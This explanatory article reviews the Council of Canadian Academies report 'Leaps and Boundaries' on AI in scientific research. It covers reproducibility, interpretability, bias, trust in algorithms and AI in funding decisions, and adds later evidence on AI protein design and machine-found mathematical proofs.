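# The Council of Canadian Academies report "Leaps and Boundaries" on the ethics, trust and risks of AI in research

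## Who wrote the report, what they were asked, and what evidence they used

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022) is an expert assessment of the legal, ethical, social and policy problems that arise when scientists and engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) in their research. Its nine authors noted that most writing on responsible AI concerns applications that can infringe on people's rights or privacy. They examined the less studied use of AI in laboratories and design offices, where the main concerns are whether a finding is reliable when a machine has done part of the work, whether anyone can explain it, and who is responsible for the harm if it is wrong.

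### The Council, its sponsors and the panel

The Council of Canadian Academies published "Leaps and Boundaries" on 10 May 2022. The Council is a private non-profit body in Ottawa that brings together experts to review existing evidence on public policy questions. It was founded by the Royal Society of Canada and the national academies of engineering and health sciences, and federal grants have supported its core operations since 2005. Its panel members serve without pay.

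The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, asked the question. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, supported the request, as did the three federal research funders known as the Tri-Agencies: the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC).

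These sponsors had a stake in the panel's findings. CIFAR leads the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the national funding programme that began in 2017. The NRC runs a programme that develops AI for scientific design, and the Tri-Agencies write rules of conduct that fell within the panel's remit. Early discussions with the sponsors also helped to settle the report's scope. The Council states in its standard disclaimer that the opinions are the panel's own. The panel showed some sign of independence by reporting the concern that the strategy had concentrated money and activity in a handful of institutions and regions.

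The main question was what legal and regulatory, ethical, social and policy challenges come with deploying AI for research design and discovery in Canada. The sponsors also asked more specific questions, including how AI changes ordinary scientific and engineering practice, how researchers can keep results reproducible and valid, and which policies Canada and other countries had already put in place. They asked what individual researchers and teams need to consider, such as bias and sex and gender, and how to support ethical practice among them.

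Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, chaired the panel. Its members included Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a scholar of new media. Abhishek Gupta founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and B. Courtney Doagoo worked as a consultant at KPMG and held a fellowship on AI and society. Richard Isnor managed research at St. Francis Xavier University. Julien Billot came from industry, as head of Scale AI, a federally backed consortium in Montréal that applies AI to products and supply chains. Raymond Spiteri is a computer scientist, and Ross King has built "robot scientists", automated laboratories in which software forms hypotheses and runs experiments to test them.

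The report cites some of the panel members' own research. It uses King's papers to support the claim that AI can make experiments easier to repeat, and draws on Leonelli's work to discuss how standards of repetition differ between disciplines. This is normal, since expert panels recruit people who have published on the subject, but those passages reflect the views of participants in the debate.

### How the panel gathered its evidence

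The panel met five times over eight months in 2021 and 2022, always online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It did what it called a semi-structured literature review, searching the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, and using a program called VOSviewer to refine the keywords after each round. Most of the results were off topic, including work on the technical side of AI systems and on the ethics and law of AI in society at large.

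The panel therefore relied on grey literature, meaning the policy documents and reports that governments and non-profit organisations publish outside academic journals. It singled out a 2017 report on machine learning from Britain's Royal Society as seminal. It sometimes cited journalism for recent scientific advances. Its sources on AI-designed quantum experiments and on neural networks that solve hard equations are articles in *Scientific American* and *Quanta Magazine*.

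Seven outside reviewers then read a draft, and a separate monitor checked that the panel had given their comments full and fair consideration. The Council published the reviewers' names but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version before its release. This process helps guard against error, but the comments are confidential, so readers cannot find out which claims the reviewers disputed or what the panel changed in response.

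Evidence of this kind can show that a problem exists, explain how it arises and identify gaps in the rules, but it is much less useful for judging how often the problem occurs. The panel ran no experiments, and it did not publish how many works its search returned or a rule for weighing them. Its statement that AI systems "may produce inaccurate or skewed results" describes a known mechanism and cannot be used to estimate how many Canadian projects have gone wrong.

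Another weakness of policy documents is that they record intentions rather than practice. The panel cited a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which the most prominent principles were transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. The panel added that most such documents don't explain how to put their principles into action or provide any means of ensuring compliance.

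The search found little because, by 2021, few scholars had treated the ethics of AI in science as a separate topic. The panel therefore often had to reason by analogy from fields such as hiring, criminal justice and healthcare. How well these analogies hold depends on the research. Software that picks out anomalies in astronomical data, one of the panel's own examples, has no bearing on anyone's human rights.

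### What the panel meant by AI

Most of these systems use machine learning. A machine-learning system adjusts a mathematical model until it fits a set of examples, called the training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a model fitted to thousands of labelled images of cells can label new images, and its mistakes will depend heavily on which cells were in the training data.

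The Council of Canadian Academies panel declined to adopt a firm definition of AI. AI is hard to define partly because people tend to stop calling a task "real" intelligence once a machine can do it. For its deliberations, the panel took AI to be "a collection of statistical and software techniques", along with the associated data and "the social context in which they evolve". Scholars use the term "socio-technical system" for a technology considered together with its data and the people and institutions that build and use it.

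The panel's definition of AI affects where one looks for the cause of a failure. Suppose a model that predicts the properties of new materials does badly on one class of compounds. Someone who defines AI as only software would look for the fault in the algorithm and expect a programmer to fix it. Under the panel's broader definition, one would also ask which compounds earlier laboratories chose to measure, whether anyone had the funding to record failed measurements, and whether journals required authors to share their data. Funders, universities, publishers and regulators are then part of the problem, and any remedy has to involve them. "Leaps and Boundaries" therefore includes long chapters on Canada's research system and its law.

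The panel used "AI" interchangeably for machine learning, deep learning (which uses layered neural networks) and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards and penalties), except where the difference mattered to a particular example. This looseness is a drawback because these techniques do not all fail in the same way. Anyone can inspect a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, but a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers is much harder to inspect. A general statement about "AI" may be true of one and false of the other, so it helps to check which technique the underlying study examined.

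### Scope and form

The assessment covers research and development in universities, companies and government laboratories. It includes basic biomedical research, and social science where the same legal and ethical issues arise. The panel did not attempt a full account of AI in security or healthcare, and where possible it avoided health research directly involving human subjects, on which other work already existed. The decision on security may help explain why the report has so little on deliberate misuse. A good part of the text covers topics outside ethics, trust and risk, including patents and copyright, the labour market, the environmental impact of computing and Canada's competitiveness in AI.

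"Leaps and Boundaries" has no numbered recommendations. Its main chapters open with findings, and its conclusion ends with a few pages of "panel reflections". The report still gives advice, in wording of varying strength. It says that universities, funders and companies "may need to update their frameworks" for ethical research, and that decision-makers "would benefit from broader consultation". It states more firmly that "regulatory reform will be necessary" if scientists and engineers who use AI are to have some certainty about their legal position. A panel can agree on statements like these more easily than on instructions to a named agency, but they leave readers without a list against which to check what Canada has done.

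### AI in research in 2022 and in 2026

By 2022 AI was already "a widely used tool in science and engineering". Researchers used it to analyse images, predict the structures of proteins, simulate weather, search patent databases and generate mathematical conjectures. The panel thought these tools lacked autonomy, and that their achievements had required a great deal of human intervention. Many systems did one specialised task, could not easily move to another, and were poor at giving scientific reasoning for their findings. The panel's example was AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from the AI company DeepMind. Its predictions helped scientists form new hypotheses but did not explain the physics of how proteins fold.

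The panel also reproduced a diagram of how a self-directed system would work. The system would start with a model of the subject under study and a store of existing knowledge, then generate hypotheses and design experiments. A robotic system would carry out the experiments, software would analyse the results and update the model, and the cycle would repeat. Full autonomy across all these tasks was "far from the present-day capabilities of AI systems". The only target date the panel mentioned came from the Turing Nobel Challenge, an international effort launched in Britain, which hoped by 2050 to create an "AI scientist" able to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

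The panel had few doubts that AI would come to play a role in discovery equal to or larger than that of humans, and wrote that the only question was "how quickly". The Council's news release, *For better or worse*, was bolder about the timing. In it, the Council expects AI to develop new hypotheses and experiments "in the near future" and "with minimal human involvement", which fits poorly with the report's phrase "far from the present-day capabilities".

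A case from November 2026 offers a partial test of both statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), detailed two rounds of laboratory tests that OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava.

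In the first round, GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to design small proteins that would bind to them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

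In the second round, the models had an easier task, which was to redesign sequences for existing structures. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. They also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 could still bind. OpenAI also reported that its newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computational benchmark, by 43.7% of designs to 27.8%, but this result has not yet been confirmed in the laboratory.

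In 2022 the panel described AI systems as highly specialised and hard to transfer between tasks. That part of its description no longer holds, because here a general-purpose model does work that used to need a specialised one. The change in autonomy is more limited. For one target, an immune receptor, the model proposed ways the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit. But specialised models still filled in the sequences and chose what to test, and about nine designs in ten failed. The panel's caution has become outdated faster in mathematics, where AI systems now produce proofs that a computer can check.

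The report appeared about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In its survey of current uses, the panel wrote only a few sentences about language tools, saying that they could summarise research articles and "might eventually" write computer code from a text prompt. The panel's arguments about data, opacity and responsibility concern machine learning in general, so they can still be tested against later evidence, but its examples date from before most researchers had asked a chatbot a question.

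### Reception in 2022

Early coverage largely repeated the Council's message. The University of Exeter, where Leonelli worked, and Scassa's University of Ottawa both circulated text from the news release. In the trade press, *Use it or lose it, says report on Canada's AI advantage* (Lowey, 2022) opened with the danger that Canada would lose its competitive edge. Scassa told Lowey that investment needed to shift from "vertical" growth in a few strong areas of AI research to "horizontal" growth across regions and disciplines. The article covered reproducibility, bias and the conduct of research further down.

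Scassa (2022) conceded in a November editorial, *Who is Responsible for Governing AI for Science and Engineering?*, that for now it was easier to raise the necessary questions than to answer them. Scassa argued that no single institution or piece of legislation could govern AI in these fields. Governments, international bodies, research ethics boards, granting agencies, professional associations, universities and scientists themselves would all have to act.

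## Whether results produced by AI can be repeated and explained

Scientists usually trust a finding more once independent researchers have repeated it. "Reproducibility" is the extent to which such repeated studies give consistent results, and the Council of Canadian Academies panel used the word interchangeably with "replicability". The panel thought that AI could make experiments easier to repeat, but that research on AI was itself hard to repeat and that this could cause problems in other fields that adopt AI tools.

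### Better records, missing code

The optimistic side of this argument relies on Ross King's robot scientists, which log each step of an experiment as they carry it out, in a formal language whose terms have fixed meanings. A technician might write "warm briefly" in a notebook, while the robot's log would give a temperature and a number of seconds. The panel's claim that AI systems record such information "in perfect fidelity" is too strong, because a log holds only what the sensors and software capture, and a contaminated reagent might never appear in it.

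The panel also relied on a count of what authors had published. *On Reproducible AI* (Gundersen, Gil and Aha, 2018) reported that only 8% of papers at leading AI conferences came with the source code of the method, and about a third with the data used to test it. The figures come from a survey in *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which sampled 400 papers from four meetings between 2013 and 2016. The survey scored the 325 papers that reported experiments, using 16 yes-or-no items such as whether the paper specified the hardware used. No paper met all 16. The survey measured only documentation, so a determined reader might still have repeated some of the work by rewriting the missing code.

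Publishing the code alone would not have solved the problem. A neural network starts training with random numbers in its connections, and a "random seed" fixes which ones. Two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models with different scores. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern learning, such as the number of layers in the network or how much the model adjusts after each mistake, and a paper may omit them. Different hardware or software versions can round decimal numbers differently, and these small differences can build up over millions of steps. The same code also produces a different model when trained on different data, so a second team needs the exact version of the dataset and a record of which examples were used for training and which for testing.

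### Three degrees of reproducibility

The panel adopted a scale from Gundersen and Kjensmo with three degrees of reproducibility, R1 to R3, which differ in how much of the original study a second team reuses. In an invented example, a laboratory trains a program on 8,000 of its 10,000 microscope images to recognise dividing cells. The program gets 1,840 of the other 2,000 images right, or 92%. An older method gets 89%, so the laboratory reports an improvement of three percentage points. A second laboratory then tries to repeat the result.

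| Degree | What the second laboratory uses | Its result for the new program | What agreement would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The original code, settings and images | 1,840 of 2,000 (92%) | A misreported figure |
| R2 | Its own code, with the original images | 1,826 of 2,000 (91.3%) | A quirk of the original code as well |
| R3 | Its own code, with 2,000 new images from another hospital | 1,620 of 2,000 (81%) | A quirk of the original images as well |

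Suppose the first laboratory had photographed some cells twice, so that 400 of its test images were near copies of training images. The program has in effect memorised these and gets all 400 right. It gets 1,440 of the remaining 1,600 right, or 90%, so most of the reported improvement over the older method is not real. This fault is called data leakage, because information about the test has leaked into the training. The R1 check reproduces the inflated score exactly, and the R2 check comes close to it, because both use the same images. Only the R3 check, which uses new images, exposes the problem.

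R1 needs the most disclosure, since the second team must have the code, the settings and the data, yet it confirms only that one program gave one result on one dataset. R3 needs only a good description of the method, and success would suggest that the method works on cells in general. But a laboratory loses nothing by publishing everything, because full disclosure permits all three checks. Disclosure also helps when an R3 check fails. The drop to 81% could come from the duplicated images, a different microscope or a mistake in the second laboratory's code, and it would be hard to tell which without the original materials.

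Authors still have reasons to disclose less. Gundersen, Gil and Aha pointed out that documentation takes effort from the original team but mainly benefits whoever checks the work. If outsiders can reproduce a result from only a sketch of the method, the authors have done less work and can claim the result is more general. Pressure to publish quickly also discourages disclosure.

The scale suits computer experiments, but the panel, drawing on Leonelli's work, doubted that one standard could serve every field. Neuroscientists may repeat an animal experiment to find differences between laboratories that affect how to interpret the data, without expecting to match the first result. Palaeontologists may have a single fossil whose value as evidence depends on its being unique. If they analyse it with AI, others can rerun or rewrite the software, but an R3 check would need a second fossil, which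 nobody can supply. The code-sharing figures cover research on AI, so they don't show how often astronomers or chemists who use AI withhold their code.

### What happened when people tried to repeat the work

The 2018 article's first author later led a direct test, reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). The team chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting the authors, and reproduced 11 at least in part. They succeeded with six of the seven papers that had both code and data available, and five of the 15 that had only data.

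This supports the panel's view that openness matters, but only some of its reasons for thinking that sharing code is not enough. Every attempt failed in the five cases where the dataset named in the paper did not match the version online, and in the four where the authors had not explained how they divided their data. By contrast, the team found unspecified random seeds only in papers it reproduced. One likely reason is that the team counted a result as reproduced if it led to the same conclusion, even when the numbers differed. Seeds matter more when someone wants the exact figure, or when one method beats another by a fraction of a point. The study could not test whether code alone is enough, because the team attempted no paper that had code but lacked data.

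Estimates of how much AI research is reproducible depend on how reproducibility is tested. In an essay for the OECD, Gundersen cited the epidemiologist John Ioannidis's suggestion that 70% of it is not reproducible. Gundersen and colleagues also discuss the work of Edward Raff, who tried to write new code for the methods in 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with about 63%. Raff's sample was skewed towards statistical methods he knew well, which may have raised the rate.

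AI research has become much more open since the period the panel described. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Papers were counted if they mentioned a link to code, even if the link no longer worked or the code was incomplete, but even allowing for this, the panel's figure of 8% is out of date.

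Coakley and colleagues also estimated that the share of reproducible papers had grown from 28% to 64%. They did not repeat any experiments to get this figure. In 2024, 64% of papers had both open code and open data, and 27% had open data only. They multiplied these shares by the success rates from the 22-paper study, 86% and 33%, and added the results:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The 86% figure is six papers out of seven, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The rise in sharing is well established, but the reproducibility figure is a rough estimate.

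### The panel's remedies

The panel listed several ways to make AI research easier to check, including the checklist that the NeurIPS conference asks authors to complete, which covers matters such as code, data and settings. Coakley and colleagues found no sign that such checklists had sped up improvements in documentation. They followed seven kinds of documentation at five conferences, and only 15 of the 35 trends rose faster after the conference introduced its checklist or guideline, compared with about 17 expected by chance. Descriptions of hardware were the exception and improved at every conference. Some of the other items may have had little room to rise, but sharing was already growing before the checklists were introduced, so the checklists cannot be the main cause of that growth.

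Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, have stronger indirect support. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what uses they recommend. Datasheets address poor descriptions of data, which caused more problems in the 22-paper study than poor descriptions of code did. That study did not test datasheets themselves.

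Some data must stay private, such as medical records or company secrets. For these cases, the panel cited proposals by Carter and colleagues. Reviewers could work in a protected computing environment where they can read the data and models but not export them, sign a confidentiality licence, or watch the authors demonstrate the code on video. These arrangements let a few approved people do something like an R1 check, which is better than no check but still tests the finding on only one dataset.

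AI may also do some of the work of replication. The panel mentioned a tool from IBM Research that recreates unpublished code from the description in a paper, and Coakley and colleagues point to newer tools such as OpenPub, which generates runnable notebooks to help with replication. Because the recreated code is new, running it on the original data amounts to an R2 check. If the paper's description was vague, the code will rest partly on guesses, and a failed check may be only weak evidence against the original finding.

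### Black boxes and the horse with a watermark

A result can pass many of these checks even if no one knows why the AI system produced it. A "black box" is an AI system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose inner workings are not understood. Many neural networks are black boxes even to the people who designed them.

The panel's best example was an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed in 2019. The system did well on a widely used set of test pictures, partly because many of the horse photographs carried a watermark naming their source, which it had learned to associate with horses. It also associated a certain patterned border with aeroplanes. Another laboratory could have rerun the system, or rebuilt it from scratch, and obtained the same high score, because the watermarks were in the shared pictures. Someone had to examine what the system was responding to, or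 test it on horse pictures without watermarks, to find the fault.

This is one reason the panel preferred systems that people can understand, a quality it called "explainability" or "interpretability". Another is that science aims to explain. A chemist whose model predicts that a compound is toxic will want to know which part of the molecule is responsible, because that may reveal a mechanism and suggest a safer design. The panel conceded that accuracy alone is sometimes enough for progress. If a team uses an unexplained ranking to choose 100 compounds out of a million for laboratory tests, the tests will weed out the bad predictions. But when the prediction itself is the published finding, there is no later test to reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

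Rudin and Radin (2019) challenged the belief that AI systems must be less accurate if they are to be interpretable. Some researchers hold this belief because the most accurate systems are often the most opaque. Rudin and Radin reviewed interpretable systems in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision that were at least as accurate as black boxes. They also argued that people who can see how a model works can find and correct its mistakes, which may make it more accurate. Their examples show that the trade-off is not inevitable, but not that every problem has an equally accurate interpretable model. Most of the examples also come from outside the laboratory.

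*AI for Science* (Berens, Cranmer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earth science that is closer to the panel's subject. It describes models that use known physical equations, such as those for how water evaporates, and apply machine learning only to the biological processes that no one can yet write as equations. Building in the physics made the models more reliable and easier for scientists to interpret. This approach works where researchers already know much of the answer. AlphaFold, by contrast, was scientifically valuable even though it did not explain how proteins fold.

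Some models, such as small decision trees, are explainable by design because people can read their logic directly. Neural networks usually need a "post-hoc" explanation, in which researchers use a separate technique after training to work out what the network does. An explanation can be global, covering the logic of the whole model, or local, covering a single result. A map of the pixels that led a network to label one photograph "horse" is post-hoc and local. It might reveal that the network used the watermark in that photograph, but researchers would have to examine many more photographs to learn how far it relied on watermarks in general. A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the network, a risk that small decision trees avoid because they need no separate explanation.

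None of this guarantees that a person will understand the result. The panel said that AI might produce findings beyond human comprehension, and it cited a demanding standard that Muggleton and colleagues call "ultra-strong machine learning". To meet it, a system must teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then do better at the task than someone who has studied only the training data.

### Certainty and understanding in mathematics

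Mathematicians can now be certain of a result that nobody understands. In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are all zeros and ones and whose output lies between 0 and 1. It states that if the output varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. This matters for quantum computing because a quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" can be written as a polynomial of this kind. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by repeatedly reading the most influential input until the answer is nearly settled, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one.

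*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof on 6 November. PSI's research system ran a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and a version in Lean, a proof language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

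Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted to not yet understanding the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, provided that people have checked that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but it does not explain why the theorem is true. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford explained this in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They arranged the argument around four main steps, connected each to earlier mathematics, and accepted weaker numerical bounds than the original to make the ideas clearer. Anthropic's public models helped them, so AI contributed to the understanding as well as the proof.

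The history of the same conjecture shows that a readable argument can be wrong. In 2019 two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a 19-page proof. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it had looked "very approachable and clear" to him, but it turned out to contain an error.

Other recent proofs are certain but hard to understand. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. It came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the problem, could not read the paper without help from AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code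 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). No one will read all of that, and the panel's worry about unintelligible results now has real examples.

Most empirical science has no equivalent of Lean. A formal proof contains everything a checker needs, so outsiders can verify PSI's theorem even though they cannot run the model that found it. An experiment depends on things outside the paper, such as whether an instrument was accurate or a sample was typical. For this reason, Gundersen and colleagues worry about experiments on commercial language models, whose developers often release neither the code nor the training data. Software can confirm that a program ran as written and that someone added up the scores correctly, but it could not have shown from the code and scores whether the horse classifier would work on photographs without watermarks,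 because the test set did not cover them.

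## Bias in data, misplaced trust and the use of AI in funding decisions

The horse classifier failed because of a quirk in its training pictures. People often call such quirks "bias", but they also use the word for problems with different causes and remedies. The Council of Canadian Academies panel distinguished three main meanings.

### Three meanings of bias

Statistical bias is systematic error in data or results, for example from sampling or measurement. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has this bias. Taking more readings won't reduce the error, because they will all be wrong by the same amount.

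Discriminatory bias means unfair results for a person or group based on an irrelevant characteristic. One of the panel's cases comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on care for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients as less in need. The outcome could be unfair even if the cost predictions were accurate.

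Inductive bias refers to the assumptions a learning system needs in order to generalise from its training data to new cases. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 2, 4 and 6. Most people would expect the input 4 to give 8, but that assumes a straight line, and infinitely many curves pass through the same three points. Without such an assumption, a system could not make a prediction. If its assumptions are too loose, it may fit accidental patterns in the training data and do badly on new data, which is called overfitting. Researchers can reduce overfitting by collecting more data or choosing a simpler model, but they cannot eliminate inductive bias.

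### When chemists choose the data

Human habits can bias data even when the data isn't about people. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied how chemists make crystals of amine-templated metal oxides. Chemists heat metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that helps shape the crystal. They found that 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the reported compounds. Unpublished laboratory notebooks showed similar habits in the choice of reaction conditions.

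The team ran 548 randomly generated experiments to test whether the popular choices worked best, and found no correlation between the popularity of a reactant or condition and success. They then trained machine-learning models to predict whether a reaction would work. Models trained on the smaller, random dataset did better than models trained on larger datasets of reactions people had chosen.

A hypothetical example shows how less data can be better. If chemists nearly always heat a mixture to 90°C, a thousand of their records contain a lot of information about 90°C and almost none about 60°C or 120°C. Fifty reactions at random temperatures would show roughly where crystals stop forming. Published data also underrepresents failed reactions because journals favour those that worked, and a model cannot learn the boundary between success and failure from successes alone. Joshua Schrier, who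 co-wrote the study, told Chemistry World that including failures "is essential for generating predictive machine learning models".

The study covers one family of reactions, and random experiments are useful only if a reasonable share of them succeed. In a search for one working drug among millions of compounds, a few hundred random tests might all fail. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a larger dataset is always better.

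### Discrimination and how to prevent it

In the panel's view, AI used for discovery seldom discriminates directly, because it makes no decisions about people. A wrong prediction about crystals, for example, does not deny anyone a job. But someone could later use an inaccurate finding to justify unfair treatment, and the finding is harder to challenge if it came from a black box. Software that helps decide who receives a grant, however, can discriminate directly.

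The panel's first remedy was to record where data came from and how people collected and processed it, for instance in the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed. It also wanted researchers to document their modelling choices, such as what to predict and how to label the examples. With the hospital software, a complete history of the cost data might not have revealed the problem, but a developer who had to write down why cost was a good measure of illness might have noticed it.

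Computer scientists have developed methods to detect and reduce discriminatory patterns in data and models. The panel thought these methods insufficient because, even after someone has checked the data, people can apply a model to the wrong problem, fail to supervise it, or discriminate on purpose. Technical changes can still be effective. Obermeyer and colleagues found that most of the disparity disappeared when the software predicted health as well as cost. But someone first had to recognise that cost was the wrong target, which no automatic check of the cost predictions would have revealed.

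The panel also recommended more diverse teams. Women made up fewer than 22% of AI and data science professionals worldwide in 2018, and about 24% in Canada. The evidence for this remedy is less direct: the panel cited Hofstra and colleagues (2020), who found that researchers from groups under-represented in their discipline produced more novel work. That is a good reason to recruit them, but it does not show that diverse teams build less discriminatory models. Hofstra and colleagues also found that other scholars were less likely to take up this novel work, so software that judges research by its citations may undervalue it.

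### Data about Indigenous Peoples

Scientists who share data often follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. Following them makes data more useful for training AI, but the panel found the principles incomplete because they cover the practical side of sharing and leave out social and ethical questions, including who has power over the data and how researchers have treated the people it describes.

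Indigenous scholars and data specialists in the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, developed the CARE principles to fill this gap. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Suppose a university holds well-labelled health records from a First Nation in a standard format. The records could meet every FAIR principle even if the community had no say in which companies trained models on them. Under CARE, the community would have authority over such uses and should benefit from them. The principles cover scientific data as well as traditional knowledge.

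The CARE and FAIR principles can work together, since data can be "accessible" under FAIR even if users need permission to see it. CARE adds the question of who should give that permission. The panel noted that small samples often skew data about Indigenous people in cities and small communities, and that Canadian health data often does not distinguish Indigenous patients from others. Collecting more data could correct this, but communities may reasonably refuse if they expect to lose control of it.

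### Why people trust machines too much or too little

Bad data does less damage if a model's users know when to doubt its results. The panel described two ways their judgement can go wrong. With automation bias, people trust a result more because a machine produced it, and with algorithmic aversion, they prefer human judgement even after seeing that an algorithm is more accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) demonstrated algorithmic aversion. In several of their experiments, participants and a statistical model both predicted how well business school applicants would do. Some participants saw how the model performed before choosing whether to stake a bonus on its forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Small errors by the model consistently reduced their confidence in it, while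 larger errors by a person did not have the same consistent effect.

Logg and colleagues (2018) found the opposite tendency. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate, and could then change their guess. Everyone received the same estimate, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from people, even though they didn't learn how the algorithm worked.

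Lopez and colleagues (2019) asked 1,187 people online to judge how well sketched boats would function. Some of the sketches were drawn by people and some by a machine-learning system. Participants rated the machine's sketches as somewhat more functional, and the difference grew when labels revealed who or what had made each sketch. The panel saw this as possible automation bias. But the machine's sketches also did better in a computer simulation run as a check, so the participants' preference was partly correct, and only the increase that came from the labels is clear evidence of bias.

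These results are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's had. This suggests that people may trust a new system too readily and then abandon it too quickly after seeing it make a mistake. Scientists may also differ from the general public. In another of Logg's experiments, professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The panel found little or no research on trust in AI within science and engineering.

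The experiments are also in tension with the panel's view in "Leaps and Boundaries" that people would probably need interpretable AI before they trusted it with funding decisions and peer review. The panel cited European Commission and OECD frameworks that treat explainability as vital to trust. Yet Logg's participants followed a black-box algorithm, and Logg and colleagues suggested that more information might increase lay people's doubts.

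The tension largely disappears if one separates being trusted from deserving trust. A confident tone or a label may be enough to make people trust a system. A system deserves trust for a particular task if it is reliable at that task. An explanation can help people check its reliability, as it did when researchers discovered the watermarks in the horse pictures, but a misleading explanation could make people trust a bad system more. Funders should therefore ask for evidence of reliability even when the public accepts a system.

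### How AI could entrench past funding patterns

When the panel wrote its report, publishers and funding agencies already used software to detect plagiarism and assign reviewers. The panel expected AI to do more of the work of judging research, and worried that it would favour people and fields that had succeeded before.

One reason is that AI learns from past decisions, so if earlier committees undervalued young researchers or unfamiliar methods, a model trained on their scores will tend to do the same. The panel added that committees are already hard for outsiders to understand, and an opaque model might be no easier.

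Predictions of impact can also be self-fulfilling. The panel discussed a program by Weis and Jacobson that predicts which research will be influential. Weis and Jacobson suggested that it could help to design funding strategies. Suppose two fields each produce ten papers per million dollars. A model wrongly predicts that the first is more promising, so a funder gives it $6 million and the second $4 million. The first field then publishes 60 papers and the second 40. If the funder counts papers without adjusting for funding, the prediction looks correct, and a model retrained on these figures will favour the first field again.

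Access to AI could itself become an advantage in winning funding. The panel gave the example of a robotic arm that could do a year's worth of one person's toxicology tests in a day. A laboratory with such a machine can put more results in its next funding application. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of past success to bring further success, and the panel feared a new version in which merit depended increasingly on a laboratory's AI. Computing power and AI specialists are expensive and often concentrated in private companies. The panel found almost no public information on which Canadian researchers had access to AI, so it could not measure the gap.

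### Evidence since the report

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, supports part of this worry. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago, where one co-author works, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

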